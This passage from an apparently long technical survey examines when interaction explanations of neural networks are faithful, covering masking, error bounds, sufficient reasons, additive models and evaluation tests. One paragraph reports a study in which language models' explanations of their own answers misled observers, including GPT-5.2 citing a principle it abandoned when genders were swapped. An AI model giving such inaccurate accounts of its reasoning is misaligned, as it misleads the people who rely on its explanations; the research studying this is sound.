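If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the metric is one third. A negative value means the explanation misled the observer.

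Another notion concerns sets of variables that settle the decision. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, call a set a sufficient reason if the network predicts the same class whenever the variables in the set keep their values. They distinguish three versions by what happens to the other variables:

- baseline: the others take fixed baseline values;
- probabilistic: the others take random values, and the class stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ;
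- robust: the class stays the same for every combination of values that the others can take within a stated range.

Other notions of faithfulness also depend on what happens inside the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. To be explanatorily faithful, its intermediate results must also closely match the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, on inputs from a stated distribution.

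Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a network's weights into many small components and estimate which ones matter for each input. Ideally, wholly or partly removing any combination of the components that don't matter leaves the output unchanged.

### When matching is necessary

Let f(x′) be the network's output for an input x′, and h(x′) the output that the explanation predicts. Suppose a notion of faithfulness requires |h(x′) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ in some set of inputs D. If D contains all 2^n masked inputs, then the explanation's predictions for them satisfy

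|g(S) − v(S)| ≤ ε for every S.

With ε = 0, this is the matching condition, so any notion of faithfulness that requires exact predictions on all possible inputs also requires matching. The argument also covers masking with random replacement values if D contains every input the replacement can produce, because if each prediction is off by at most ε, their average is too. The agreement condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the same kind of bound when its interventions include every masking.

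The tolerance limits the interactions less tightly. An AND interaction of order k is an alternating sum of 2^k scores, each of which can be wrong by ε, so the effects calculated from g and from v satisfy

|I_g(S) − I_v(S)| ≤ 2^k·ε.

Errors with alternating signs reach this limit. The order-two Faith-Banzhaf fit in the running example reaches it because its eight errors of 0.25 add up to 2, the third-order effect it leaves out.

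The bound is too loose to be useful at high orders. Li and Zhang allow an error of 5 percent of the difference between the unmasked and fully masked scores. This limits the error in a pair's AND effect to 20 percent of that difference, in a third-order effect to 40 percent, in a fifth-order effect to 160 percent, and in a tenth-order effect to 51 times the difference.

Independent errors partly cancel, but the standard error of an order-ten effect is still 32 times that of a single score. Related errors can also grow quickly. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports experiments that added small random changes to the input, which affect many masked versions at once. The variance of the interactions rose roughly exponentially with order.

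An explanation can therefore predict every masked score closely and still be badly wrong about individual high-order interactions. To guarantee that an order-ten interaction is accurate to within 0.1, an analyst would need every relevant score to be accurate to within about 0.0001.

A small average error guarantees even less. If the root mean squared error over the 1,024 masked versions of a ten-variable input is 0.01, the explanation could still get one score wrong by 0.32 if it is exact on all the others.

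### Faithful explanations that do not match

Matching is no longer necessary once D leaves out some of the masked inputs. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1, and the network computes x1·x2. The explanation "the output is x1" is correct for every input in the data, and its consistency and sufficiency, as Dasgupta and colleagues define them, are both 1. But with a baseline of 0, masking x2 in the input (1, 1) gives (1, 0), where the explanation predicts 1 and the network outputs 0.

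The explanation is therefore adequate only while x1 and x2 stay equal. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They hold that people may need to reassess faithfulness in each setting where they use the network.

An explanation can also be perfectly consistent without matching. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this for SHAP, whose terms add up to the score after the analyst adds a constant that is the same for every input. Two inputs with the same attributions must therefore have the same score, and so the same label. The proof relies only on efficiency, so it holds however badly the attributions predict the masked scores. An interaction explanation that matches is perfectly consistent for the same reason, but this result is not very informative, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same list of effects. Dasgupta and colleagues also show that nobody can verify the faithfulness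 of a black-box explanation system unless its explanations compress the data, which roughly means that many inputs share an explanation.

An explanation of the label alone does not have to match the scores either. Suppose the network in the running example outputs "positive" whenever its score is at least 3. The rule "positive if a and b are both present, otherwise negative" gives the right label for all eight masked inputs but does not give their scores. It leaves out c, which raises the score from 4 to 6 when a and b are present but never changes the label.

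A short explanation of a label can omit causes as well as amounts. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) examines this problem in networks that classify graphs. Suppose the class is "contains at least one edge". Any single edge is then a complete and minimal justification. But if the graph has other edges, deleting the chosen one doesn't change the prediction, so the explanation fails a test that requires such a change. The paper concludes that minimal explanations of this kind and explanations that show every possible cause are "fundamentally misaligned". An explanation that matches the scores includes every edge, since a single OR effect for the set of all edges reproduces those scores.

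An analyst may accept some error to get a shorter explanation. The theorem of Zhang, He and colleagues on restricted explanations implies that an exact match is impossible if the network needs more terms than the explanation has. Under a graded notion of faithfulness like Jacovi and Goldberg's, exact matching isn't necessary, but the bound of ε on each masked score still applies whenever the claim covers the masked inputs.

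### Other inputs with the same variables

Conversely, an explanation can match the network on all the masked inputs but give no prediction, or a wrong one, for every other input. The following three functions agree on all four masked versions of (1, 1) with a baseline of 0.

| Input | x1·x2 | x1²·x2 | min(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
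| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

All three functions have the same exact AND explanation, a pair interaction of 1. This explanation gives no prediction at (0.5, 0.5) without an added rule, and a rule that uses only the explanation can be right there for at most one of the three functions. For example, scaling the effect in proportion to each variable gives 0.25, which is right for the product and wrong for the other two. A second baseline does distinguish the functions. With 0.5 in place of 0, their pair interactions are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5.

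Matching is enough in one case, when every variable has only two possible values and the baseline is always the other value, because the masked inputs are then all the possible inputs. If any variable has a third value, masking no longer produces every input. For example, ten variables with three values each have 59,049 possible inputs, and the masked versions of any one input make up less than 2 percent of them.

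The related questions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are mostly outside that small fraction. The paper uses 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. The two questions in a pair differ in at most two features, and both come from real data, so a patient's age changes to another age group instead of being hidden. We can't infer how a network would respond to an older patient from how it responds when the age is hidden.

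The paper tested 18 language models' explanations of their own answers. The explanations gave observers 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement in their predictions. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the questioners swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Masking the word "men" could measure how much the answer depends on that word, but it wouldn't show how the answer changes when the two groups are swapped.

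The result of such a test depends on which related inputs the tester chooses. Changing one feature at a time can't test interactions, and inserting random words produces unnatural questions. If the new question is too different, the observer may fail to predict the model's answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation. For example, a model's explanation of why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea might compare their weights. An observer who knows this still can't predict the model's answer to "Does a pea weigh as much as a dollar bill?" without knowing what weight the model assigns to the bill.

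*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* bases its case for interactions on matching and two other findings. Strong interactions in one input usually recur in others, and a recurring interaction tends to favour the same class each time. These findings provide evidence about other inputs, which matching cannot do, but they describe a general tendency and don't give the network's score for any particular new input.

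### Sets that settle the decision

Matching is enough to find baseline sufficient reasons when there are two classes and the explanation uses the same baseline. When the inputs outside a set S are masked, the predicted class depends only on v(S), so the analyst can check any set by adding up the effects within it. With the threshold of 3 in the running example, the smallest sufficient set is a and b. With more than two classes, the analyst needs a matching explanation for each class's score, because the network predicts the class with the highest score.

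Matching the average score exactly is not enough for the probabilistic version. Suppose the score is 10 for 40 percent of the random replacements and −1 for the other 60 percent, and a score above 0 means "positive". The average is 3.4, which counts as "positive", but most replacements score below 0.

Nor is matching enough for the robust version. Take the function

f = x1 − 4·x2·(1 − x2),

with the class "positive" if f is at least 0.5, at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of 0. On all four masked inputs f equals x1, so the exact explanation is a single effect of 1 for x1, and x2 seems irrelevant. But f(1, 0.5) is 0, so changing x2 from 1 to 0.5 changes the class.

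Conversely, a proof that a set settles the class doesn't have to include any scores. The proof does constrain the scores if the baseline values are permitted, because every masked input that keeps the set must then have the original class. In practice, the permitted range is often a small neighbourhood of the input that usually excludes the baseline, and then the proof gives no information about the masked inputs.

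Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason in a general network is NP-complete for the baseline version, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The robust version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. It requires both searching for a set and proving that no values of the other variables change the network's output class. Approximation doesn't help much, because for the baseline and probabilistic versions it is NP-hard even to guarantee a set within a factor slightly below n of the smallest, where n is the number of input variables. Keeping all the variables already achieves a factor of n.

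Bassan and colleagues propose training the network to output a small sufficient reason along with its prediction. The training runs each input through the network a second time with the variables outside the proposed set replaced, and penalizes changes in the predicted class and large sets. Like the training with masks described earlier, this method doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network.

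### Guarantees for additive models with interactions

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study how interactions make robust sufficient reasons harder to find. They use neural additive models, which are networks with the form

F(x) = b + Σ_T f_T(x_T),

where each component f_T is a neural network that receives only the variables in T. This looks like an interaction explanation, but f_T has a value for every setting of its variables, while an AND effect is a single number for one input.

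If every component has one variable, an analyst can find the smallest robust set with a number of verification queries that grows linearly with the number of variables. In each query, a program tries to prove that the class cannot change within a given range of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues prove that when components include interactions, even with a fixed limit on their order, the problem can be Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for general networks.

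The difficulty comes from variables that belong to several components. In one of the paper's examples, the input is (1, 0, 1), the score is f₁₂ + f₂₃, and the class is positive if the score is at least 0. The analyst fixes x1 and x3 and lets x2 vary:

| x2 | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 either way, so x1 and x3 determine the class. Showing this requires considering both components together, since either one alone can fall to −2.

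Refaeli and colleagues avoid the joint calculation by using a stricter condition, strong sufficiency, which lets components use different values for the same free variable. Here x2 can be 0 in f₁₂ and 1 in f₂₃, which gives a total of −4, so the set fails the condition. The set is wrongly rejected, since no input has both values of x2, but any set that meets the stricter condition is also sufficient in the ordinary sense.

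The advantage is that the analyst can calculate each component's worst case separately. Let Δ_T be the largest amount by which f_T can move the score towards the other class when its free variables change. A set is strongly sufficient if and only if

Σ_T Δ_T ≤ |F(x)|.

In the example, the two amounts are 0 and 5, which add up to more than the score of 1. An optimization program can then search for the smallest set that satisfies the inequality. The number of rounds grows only linearly with the size of the model, although each round still includes NP-hard problems.

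The stricter condition is unnecessary if the interactions form small, separate groups. Refaeli and colleagues merge all components that share variables, so f₁₂ and f₂₃ become one component with a worst-case loss of 0, and the algorithm accepts the set. After merging, no variable belongs to two components, so the stricter and ordinary conditions are equivalent if each variable has its own limit on how far it can change.

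Refaeli and colleagues also state the guarantee for limits on total change, but it can fail there. For example, if the inputs can move a straight-line distance of 0.1 from (0, 0), the score 0.15 + x1 + x2 can fall by at most about 0.14, so the class is safe with no variable fixed. The algorithm allows each component the full 0.1, computes a loss of 0.2 and fixes a variable unnecessarily.

They compared both approaches with two greedy searches on nine tabular datasets, using interactions between pairs of variables. The greedy searches start with all the variables and remove one whenever a verifier can still prove that the class won't change. The merging method found the smallest sets on average for every dataset. On German Credit, its sets contained 31 percent of the variables, compared with 55 and 66 percent for the greedy searches. Strong sufficiency was the fastest method on eight datasets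 but gave the smallest sets on only four. On COMPAS it needed 51 percent of the variables, while the better greedy search needed 40. Even though the models were built with limited interactions, the merging method had much more difficulty finishing when the interaction order rose to four.

These guarantees don't apply to an interaction explanation of an ordinary network, even one with few terms. For example, the function x1 − 4·x2·(1 − x2) has one AND effect at (1, 1) and no interactions, but a calculation based only on that effect would wrongly classify every value of x2 as safe.

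### Agreement with the network's internal steps

Even an explanation that predicts every possible output need not describe how the network works. The function min(x1, x2) has two simple implementations, each with one hidden unit that outputs a difference if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

- network A: x1 − max(0, x1 − x2);
- network B: x2 − max(0, x2 − x1).

A and B give the same output for every pair of numbers, so they have the same interactions at every input and for every baseline. But at (1, 0), the hidden unit is 1 in A and 0 in B, so a step-by-step account of A would fail the test of explanatory faithfulness for B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that equal outputs are not enough if the algorithms differ.

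A list of interactions has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's layers, so it can't show which steps the network takes. The terms in the list can also vary, because AND and OR effects match the same scores. Chen and colleagues found that two selections of terms for one network overlapped by at most 21 percent.

Explanatory faithfulness requires matching if its distribution includes the masked inputs, because an account that reproduces every layer also reproduces the output. If the distribution contains only ordinary inputs, a faithful account may still be wrong on masked ones.

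Comparing activations has a weakness too, because a table that recorded every layer's activations for every input in the distribution would match the network perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect a good explanation to compress what it explains, which such a table would not do.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar lookup table made of weights. For each training input, someone invents a component that produces the right output by itself and declares it unimportant for every other input. They then add one more component to make the total equal the network's real weights. On each training input, the important component reproduces the output, although its inventor never looked inside the network. An analyst also calculates AND effects without looking inside the network, using only scores.

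The requirement on removals is meant to exclude this table. If the second input's component is unimportant for the first input, putting it back must not change the output for the first input, and invented components would generally interfere with one another. The requirement covers every combination of components because effects can cancel. If one component adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5. The matching condition covers every subset of the inputs for a similar reason. Unlike the requirement on removals, it lets the output change, as long as the explanation predicts the change.

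Masking inputs doesn't test the requirement. With the hidden unit removed, network A computes x1 and network B computes x2. At (1, 0), the removal raises A's output from 0 to 1 but leaves B's at 0, so the unit matters for this input in A but not in B, a difference that can't be detected from their interactions.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to meet the requirement on a language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weights into 38,912 components. About 10,000 of these were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. When they removed random amounts of the unimportant components, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, the same loss the model had reached after about 27 percent of its training computation.

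Combinations of removals chosen to do harm had a much larger effect. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the removals that changed the predictions most and measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps, so the decomposition does not satisfy the strict requirement.

They doubt that it should. An extensive search can combine tiny random effects from parts that are practically unused, and would then rule out short descriptions that most people would consider accurate. They suggest asking for robustness to the removals that someone might realistically make, but admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. That standard seems reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model. But the claim then covers only a chosen set of the permitted removals,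 and whoever makes it should say which ones.

### Necessity and sufficiency by claim

In the table, P marks an entry that is supported by a published proof, and A marks one that follows from the arguments and examples above.

| Claim about the explanation | Is matching necessary? | Is matching sufficient? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact on a set of inputs that includes all masked ones | Yes (A) | Only if the set contains no other inputs (A) | Scores on the other inputs |
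| Within ε on such a set | Only to within ε per score, and 2^k·ε per order-k AND effect (A) | Only if the set contains no other inputs (A) | Errors on the other inputs |
| Approximate, from a restricted class of functions | No, and impossible for networks outside the class (P) | Yes, for masked inputs only (A) | The size of the error on the inputs that matter |
| Correct on ordinary data | No (A) | No, unless the masked inputs include all the data (A) | Predictions for new inputs from the intended setting |
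| Same explanation, same label | No, since SHAP has this property (P) | Yes (A) | None, but the claim means little if inputs rarely share explanations |
| A set settles the class at the baseline | No (A) | Yes, with two classes and the same baseline (A) | With more classes, a score for each |
| A set settles the class with high probability | No (A) | No (A) | How often the class changes over many replacements |
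| A set settles the class for every completion | No (A) | No (A) | A proof that covers all permitted values; finding a smallest set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete (P) |
| Same internal steps | Only if the distribution includes the masked inputs (A) | No (A) | Comparison with the activations in each layer |
| Unimportant components are removable in any combination | Only if the claim also covers the masked inputs (A) | No (A) | Removal of components, including the most harmful combinations that a search can find |

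## Testing an interaction explanation

Most of the claims in the table need evidence that the explanation can't provide. The easiest evidence to collect comes from running the network on more masked versions of the same input. Testing a method on networks whose interactions the analyst knows in advance gives stronger evidence about the method.

### Error on new masks

An analyst can test an explanation by comparing its predictions with the network's scores on inputs that weren't used to fit it. In the running example, suppose the analyst fits an additive explanation to only the four inputs that keep at most one variable. The constant is 0, and the terms for a, b and c are 1, 1 and 0. The fit is exact, but it would be exact for any scores on these four inputs, because the explanation has four terms. For ab, ac, bc and the unmasked input, the explanation predicts 2, 1, 1 and 2, while the network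 gives 4, 1, 1 and 6. R² on these four new inputs is −0.11, which is slightly worse than predicting their average score for each one.

If the analyst uses the new masks to choose the order limit or the penalty strength, those masks become part of the fit, and the reported error should come from another set of masks. The procedure that selects AND and OR terms uses all 2^n scores, so no masks are left for a later test. Comparing its final list with those scores can still show that 30 terms summarize 1,024 scores, which is a claim about compression rather than prediction.

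The analyst should also report the error separately for each number of variables kept. The best additive fit of the running example, with terms 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, has an R² over masks of 0.81, which hides large differences:

| Variables kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Root mean squared error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| R² within the group | – | −0.13 | 0.67 | – |

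Among inputs that keep one variable, the fit is worse than guessing the group's average, even though its error there is the smallest in the table. The overall R² is high mainly because scores rise with the number of variables kept. Predicting the average score for each number of variables kept, regardless of which ones, already gives an R² of 0.79.

Nearly all uniformly random masks of a long input keep about half of the variables, so it is better to draw a fixed number of masks at each of several sizes. It also helps to fit an additive explanation to the same data for comparison.

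A related published measure is explanation infidelity, one of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare. It was designed for attributions, but extends to interactions as the average of

[(v(N) − v(S)) − (g(N) − g(S))]²

over a chosen distribution of masks. Because it compares changes from the unmasked input, an error on that input affects every comparison. The additive fit above has a mean squared error of 0.75 but an infidelity of 3, since it is wrong by 1.5 when nothing is masked. The choice of masks matters here too. If each mask hides only one variable, attributions of 5, 5 and 2 have an infidelity of zero. Yet they predict that masking a and b together lowers the score by 10, and it falls by 6.

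A low error on new masks supports the explanation's predictions as a whole, but not each of its terms. The three-term and four-term explanations of the running example predict every score equally well, although one gives the pair ab an AND effect of 3 and the other an effect of 2.

### Removing what the explanation ranks highest

Removal tests need only a ranking of the interactions. The analyst masks the variables in the top-ranked interactions and checks whether the output changes, or keeps only those variables and checks whether it stays the same. The first result is usually called comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency.

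Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, used these tests to compare explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. The models, BERT and BART, classified whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The texts were premises paired with hypotheses in the SNLI dataset and claims paired with evidence in FEVER. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes this evaluation and gives an example of why pairs might help. An explanation can highlight "Rodney" as important without showing that the name in the claim corresponds to the same name in the evidence.

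The top-ranked item contains one token in the first type of explanation, two in the second and usually more in the third, which ranks span pairs. Removing more text generally changes more predictions, so a direct comparison would favour span pairs. Sun and colleagues therefore count the distinct tokens in the top k span pairs and take the same number of tokens from the other explanations. They repeat this for different values of k, average the share of predictions that change or stay the same, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen tokens.

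Span pairs did better on sufficiency, while single tokens did better on comprehensiveness. Span pairs were also the most useful to a second model trained to imitate the first model's predictions. This last result needs some caution because the second model received explanations of the predictions it had to guess, and the choice of highlighted words alone could reveal them.

The comparison uses the same number of tokens for each explanation but ignores how they are paired. Suppose one explanation pairs the first word with the fourth and the second with the fifth, and another pairs the first with the fifth and the second with the fourth. Both select the same four words, so they get identical scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The results therefore show how well each type of explanation selects words, not whether those words interact. The evaluation also allows only pairs with one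 word from each text, which excludes interactions within a single sentence, such as the one between "never" and "fails".

An analyst can test the pairing directly by masking each member separately and then both together. The sum of the two separate drops, minus the drop from masking both, is the second difference with everything else present. In the running example, this is 4 for a and b and 2 for a and c, matching the exact AND effects. For a fitted explanation of a larger input, the analyst can check whether the top-ranked pairs have larger second differences than random pairs.

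### Planting interactions in artificial languages

For an ordinary network, nobody has an independent list of the correct interactions. Jaap Jumelet and Willem Zuidema tried to create one in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* by training networks to recognize artificial languages with known rules:

- in the identity language, the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random;
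- in the bracket language, called Dyck-2, round and square brackets must nest correctly;
- in the palindrome language, each symbol in the first half has a matching symbol in the second.

Jumelet and Zuidema made invalid strings by slightly corrupting valid ones, for example by changing one bracket. Small recurrent networks then learned to tell valid strings from invalid ones without error on training or test strings. Jumelet and Zuidema reasoned that a network could do this only by using the grammar, so a faithful method should find strong interactions between the symbols that the grammar links.

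They compared several ways of measuring pair interactions. Group Ablation measures the drop in score from removing both symbols, while Archipelago measures the gain from keeping only the chosen group. They also compared the Shapley interaction index (SII), the Shapley–Taylor index (STII) and Integrated Hessians, which appeared in the section on attributions. The Hessian method uses second derivatives and needs no replacement values, and a variant multiplies these derivatives by the input.

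For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with all the others and recorded the position of the correct partner, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. With random rankings, the partner's position would average about 0.5. The table gives the results for several kinds of replacement values.

| | Identity: zeros | Identity: valid strings | Identity: corrupted strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | Brackets: valid strings | Brackets: conditional draws |
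|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | – |
| SII | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| STII | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | – |

The Hessian scored 0.93 on the identity language but 0.41 on brackets, and its variant scored 0.66 on the identity language and 0.54 on brackets. On palindromes, every method that used zeros as replacement values scored between 0.36 and 0.51, while Group Ablation and the two Shapley indices reached 1.00 with replacements from valid strings. The replacement values therefore mattered at least as much as the formula. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail", which is too strong, since each scored 1.00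 on the identity language with one kind of replacement.

The perfect bracket scores also depended on the analyst knowing the rule. Replacing a bracket with the other type makes a string invalid unless the matching bracket is replaced too. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that ordinary text has no such replacement. Conditional draws did almost as well without such a replacement, but they were easy to obtain only because the languages were so small. The scores measure only how the interactions rank, so a method that doubled every interaction would score the same.

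Jumelet and Zuidema then used natural text and a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable English. They had no planted rule to compare against, so they checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on in a grammatical parse.

| | Zeros | Padding token | Words drawn independently | Words drawn jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
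| SII | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| STII | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.58 | 0.52 | – | – |

Zeros, which had done poorly on the artificial languages, now gave some of the best results. Jumelet and Zuidema warn that success on small artificial tasks may not carry over to natural text, which they consider an open problem. They also suggest that the language model may have relied less on grammatical dependencies than they expected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because a low score could come from a bad method or from a network that doesn't follow the parse.

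Later tests have mostly used mathematical functions with interactions built in. Zheng, Deng and Zhang trained networks on 20 such functions to test their measures for groups of inputs, and Butler and colleagues simulated scores with and without nested interactions. With simulated scores, the correct answer is certain, but the test doesn't involve a trained network.

### Building the network by hand

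A rule planted in the training data is the correct explanation only if the network uses it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on data where objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The classifier reached 100 percent training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation method that correctly ignored the centre would have failed a test based on the intended rule.

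Perfect accuracy on test strings is stronger evidence, but even that doesn't show that a network checks nesting in the bracket language. A valid string has equal numbers of opening and closing round brackets, and the same is true of square brackets. Changing any single bracket makes at least one of these pairs of counts unequal, so a network could reject every corrupted string just by counting.

The near-perfect scores for interactions suggest that the networks did more than count. A network that only counted brackets would accept "()()" after the first and last brackets were changed to square ones, just as it would if a real pair were changed, so the real partner should not score higher. However, this inference uses the explanation methods to show what the networks learned, while the test was supposed to use the networks to validate the methods.

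Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights themselves. Their main network has 17 layers and counts the pixels of each of several known colours. To detect a colour, it combines three detectors, each of which outputs 1 if the red, green or blue value is correct and 0 otherwise:

C = max(0, I_red + I_green + I_blue − 2).

The result is 1 only when all three values are correct, which is an AND relationship. The experiments tested attributions to pixels, but the same construction can plant interactions. With 1 for a present variable and 0 for a masked one, the running example becomes

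v = a + b + 2·max(0, a + b − 1) + 2·max(0, a + b + c − 2).

A method for AND effects should return 1 for a, 1 for b, 2 for the pair ab, 2 for all three inputs together and 0 for every other combination. If it doesn't, the error comes from the method or its settings, not from what the network learned.

In the colour-counting network, Integrated Gradients failed the test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues treat the test as a way to reject methods. A method that fails on one network can't be reliable for every network of that type, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network, which is usually less orderly than one built by hand.

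### When removal produces unfamiliar inputs

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the correct answer, they could also check the removal tests themselves. They added channels to the network that react unpredictably to colours outside the design, imitating how a trained network responds to unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked attribution methods by each of three removal tests and compared each ranking with the one based on the correct answer, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement.

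| Test | Without the unpredictable response | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (restore pixels in order of importance) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (remove them in that order) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compare attributions with changes in output) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The insertion test became almost useless. The earlier objection to masked inputs outside the training data therefore applies both to comparing explanations and to the scores they are meant to reproduce.

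One remedy, called ROAR, retrains the network on inputs without the features that an explanation ranks highest. The test inputs then resemble the training data, but each explanation method requires a new network, and the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes one copy of the network on inputs with randomly chosen features masked. During the test, it removes a random part of the top-ranked features, but never more than the maximum share of all features masked in fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning masked up to 100 of 1,000 features, a test that would otherwise remove half of a 400-feature explanation removes 100 features instead of 200.

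To check whether this works, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods and added increasing amounts of noise, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. A good test should therefore rank noisier explanations lower. The table covers image classifiers and the removal of important features. A value of −1 is a perfect result, and a positive value means that noisier explanations tended to rank higher. R-Fidelity removes random parts of the explanation without fine-tuning.

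| Images and explanation method | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing a random part of the explanation. Fine-tuning made a clear difference in only one row, though it also helped on a dataset of boiler faults when the test kept the important features. On SST-2 film reviews, plain removal already recovered the correct order overall. The assumption that noise makes an explanation worse is reasonable only if the original explanation was good, because noise can't reliably worsen one that was already wrong.

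F-Fidelity scores the fine-tuned copy, which may use the input differently from the network that the explanation describes. It can also miss an OR interaction because it limits how much of the input it removes. If either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make a review negative, removing one of them changes nothing, so a test that can remove only one word will find neither important. The analyst should therefore check that the limit lets the test remove all members of each OR interaction at once.

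### Why accepted tests disagree

Accepted tests can rank explanations in opposite orders even if every masked input resembles those the network was trained on. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a network that takes four features and gives the full input a score of 20. They compare three sets of attributions by infidelity, removing one feature at a time, and by the drop in score after keeping or removing the two highest-ranked features.

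| Attributions to features 1, 2, 3, 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop when keeping the top two (lower is better) | Drop when removing the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each set of attributions is best by one criterion. The first gives the exact drop in score from removing each feature separately. But the score is only 1 when just features 1 and 2 are present, compared with 7 when just features 2 and 3 are. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other three features are present but very little when only feature 2 is.

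Interactions cause the conflict in this example. If the four separate drops had simply added up, features 1 and 2 would have been the best pair to keep and the best pair to remove, and the first attributions would have scored best in all three comparisons. An exact interaction explanation avoids the conflict because it reproduces every score that these criteria use. A shortened explanation can still score well on one criterion and badly on another, as the equal-weight and Faith-Shap fits did in the running example.

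Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They describe eight published criteria in terms of these choices. To show how the intended use can guide the choices, they examine the notice in which a US lender must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision.

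Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments raise the log-odds by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that ranks reasons by Shapley values. It gives 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice listing two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

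Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. An interaction explanation can show whether correcting one factor is enough (an AND effect) or both need correcting (an OR effect). To test the explanation, the lender should change factors separately and together, using values typical of applicants who were just approved.

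### What to report

Because these choices can change both the explanation and its test results, anyone who publishes an interaction explanation should state:

- the masking, including what counts as one variable, what replaces it, and whether training included such inputs;
- the score, including its scale and the output it refers to;
- the type of interaction, such as AND, OR or Fourier terms, and the rule for choosing between explanations that fit equally well;
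- the highest order allowed and the threshold for dropping small terms;
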